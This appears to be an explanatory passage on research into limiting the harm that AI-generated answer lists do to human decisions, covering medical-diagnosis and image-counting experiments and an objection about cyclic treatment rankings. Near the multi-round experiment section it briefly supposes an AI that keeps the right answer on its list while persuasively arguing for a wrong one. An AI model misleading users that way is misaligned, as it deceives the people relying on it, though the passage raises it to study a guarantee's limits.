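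The assumption may fail. Suppose a doctor would have correctly diagnosed influenza on her own, but a list offering only influenza and dengue fever leads her to think harder about dengue and choose it. The list then harms her decision even though it includes the correct diagnosis. No experiment can rule this out, because no one can observe how the same doctor would diagnose the same case both with and without the list.

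A weaker, testable assumption is that shortening a list without removing the truth doesn't make people less accurate on average. The shorter list may then harm some people even when it contains the truth, as long as it helps at least as many others. Anyone it helps must have been wrong alone, so the number of people who are wrong alone limits the hidden harm.

For example, suppose people working alone are right in 77 of 100 cases, and the list omits the truth in 5 of those 77 but includes it in 20 of the 23 they get wrong. The harm is then at least 5% and could be as high as 25%. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between these bounds is often large. It is widest when the list includes the truth in many cases that people would otherwise get wrong, which is also when the list could help most.

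### Setting the limit and measuring its price

To set the limit, the designer collects past cases with known answers and records the answers people gave on their own. Under the stronger assumption, she makes the lists just long enough that (harmed cases + 1) / (total cases + 1) doesn't exceed the limit. With 199 cases, a 5% limit allows at most 9 harmed cases, and a 1% limit allows at most one. The guarantee holds only on average, and only if new cases resemble the past ones.

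Straitouri and colleagues tested this on blurred and distorted photographs that people sorted into 16 categories. At one level of distortion, people alone were right 77% of the time, and the best of five classifiers was right 85% of the time. If that classifier's list had only one entry, people would also be right 85% of the time, but they would lose every correct answer they would have given alone when the classifier was wrong. These lost answers would make up about 12% of all cases if people's errors were independent of the classifier's.

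Longer lists reduce this harm. But every setting that shortened any list caused some harm, and with all five classifiers, limiting harm to 1% ruled out the most accurate setting. These accuracies were estimated with a statistical model of how people choose. Data from 2,751 people who used one classifier's lists showed the same trade-off, although the harm was still calculated from the stronger assumption and not observed.

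The method makes harm less frequent but does not reduce the harm a wrong list does. When the list omits the correct answer, the person cannot choose it, so her accuracy falls to zero. If we count such a list as a wrong answer from the assistant, H is as large as possible.

### Separate limits for dropping and missing the truth

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a person proposes a list of possible answers, and the AI then removes some and adds others. The designer sets one limit on how often the AI removes the correct answer when the person had listed it, and another on how often the AI fails to add it when the person had missed it.

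Noorani and colleagues proved that the shortest lists meeting both limits use two thresholds on the probability of each answer. For example, the AI might keep any answer the person proposed if it is at least 2% likely, but add a new one only if it is at least 30% likely. In practice, the AI has to estimate these probabilities. The designer sets the first threshold using past cases in which people had listed the truth, and the second using cases in which they had missed it. If new cases resemble the old ones, both limits hold on average even when the AI's estimates are poor.

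Both limits can hold at once because the list can grow. The table shows this for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, diagnosing synthetic patients. A rule-based program played the doctor and proposed a list of up to two diagnoses, which included the correct one 87% of the time. The limit on harm let the AI drop the correct diagnosis from at most 1% of the lists that included it.

| Share of missed diagnoses the AI must supply | Final lists containing the truth | Average length of final list |
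|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 2.47 |
| 45% | 93% | 3.14 |
| 50% | 93% | 3.41 |
| 55% | 94% | 3.69 |

Raising the required share from 30% to 55% added an average of 1.22 diagnoses to each list. The original lists missed the correct diagnosis for only 13% of patients, so the change should supply it for about three more patients in every 100. Across those 100 patients, doctors would have about 122 extra diagnoses to consider, of which about three would be correct.

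A better model shortens the lists, although the limits themselves don't depend on the AI's quality. With a GPT-5 model, a 2% limit on dropped diagnoses and the same 55% requirement, the lists averaged 1.73 diagnoses, fewer than the 1.95 the simulated doctor had proposed. They contained the correct diagnosis 94% of the time.

A list of every known disease would satisfy both limits but would not help anyone. The guarantee covers only the list, and someone still has to make the final decision by choosing from it. Noorani and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that long lists may confuse people or slow them down.

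### An experiment with people

In *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) extended the method to conversations and tested it on 50 people. Each person saw 20 crowded pictures of shapes for one second each and guessed how many shapes of one kind, such as triangles, each picture contained. Each guess was a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI given a degraded copy of the picture then offered its own list of numbers. After another half-second look, people revised their guesses, saw the AI's updated list and gave a final answer.

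The program adjusted its thresholds after each picture, so the limits didn't depend on people behaving as they had before. Noorani and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three versions.

| Version | Permitted rate of dropping the right number | Permitted rate of failing to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

In version A, people who started with the right number abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the AI's lists kept it and 35.3% of the time when a list dropped it. In version B, people who started without the right number ended with it 35.8% of the time when the AI supplied it and 6.4% of the time when it didn't. People abandoned right answers more often in B than in A, and recovered from wrong ones more often in A than in C, as the limits were meant to ensure.

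The comparisons within a version probably exaggerate the AI's influence, because the AI was more likely to drop the right number on confusing pictures, where people may have been unsure of their guesses anyway. The comparisons between versions are fairer, but each version had only about 17 people. Noorani and colleagues also don't report how long the AI's lists were, so we can't tell how much longer the stricter limits made them.

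The two rates of about 35% come from different versions, so they only suggest that people gave up a right answer when the AI left it out about as readily as they adopted one when the AI supplied it. If people hardly distinguished good lists from bad ones, any protection came from the limits on the lists.

These limits also take time to work. Under the theorem, the error rate can exceed its limit by up to (1 + η)/(ηT), where T is the number of problems so far and η is the size of each adjustment. With η at 0.1, the excess could be 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 problems but 55 points after 20, so the limit gives little protection against an early run of errors. The theorem also doesn't restrict the messages the AI sends in a conversation, so an AI that tried to mislead could keep the right answer on its list and argue persuasively for another.

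### Three treatments in a circle

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object to using counterfactual harm to choose between options. They imagine three ways of treating patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill, and rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | One sixth die (1) | Five sixths still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
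| Strong antibiotics | Half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | Half recover, with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | Five sixths develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | One sixth recover without side effects (6) |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics give between a half and two thirds of patients a better outcome and the rest a worse one. The exact share is unknown because no trial shows how the same patient would have done under both. Weak antibiotics have the same advantage over strong ones. But leaving patients untreated gives between two thirds and five sixths of them a better outcome than weak antibiotics would. A doctor who switches whenever a change helps at least as many patients as it harms could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

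The circle arises because the comparison counts how many patients do worse but ignores how much worse they do. Sawant and Stensrud instead give each outcome a value and call a treatment harmful if its average is lower than the standard treatment's. Averages can't form a circle, and calculating them requires only the results for each group in an ordinary trial, with no assumption about what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. If the values are the ranks from 1 to 6, all three treatments average 3.5, so none is harmful compared with another. If only survival matters, both antibiotics are better than no treatment.

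This objection doesn't apply directly when every answer is either right or wrong. The number of people an assistant helps minus the number it harms then equals the change in the number of right answers, and rankings based on that change can't be circular. The objection becomes relevant if some errors are worse than others, as in medicine. Straitouri and colleagues count all errors equally and suggest weighting them by their consequences in future work.

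Two assistants can improve average accuracy equally while causing different amounts of harm, which a limit on harm is meant to capture. Suppose one assistant corrects 5 answers in 100 and spoils none, while another corrects 15 and spoils 10. Both raise accuracy by five points, so they are equally good by Sawant and Stensrud's measure if all errors matter equally, but a 5% limit on counterfactual harm would permit only the first. The choice between the two measures depends partly on whether an error the assistant causes is worse than one it fails to prevent.
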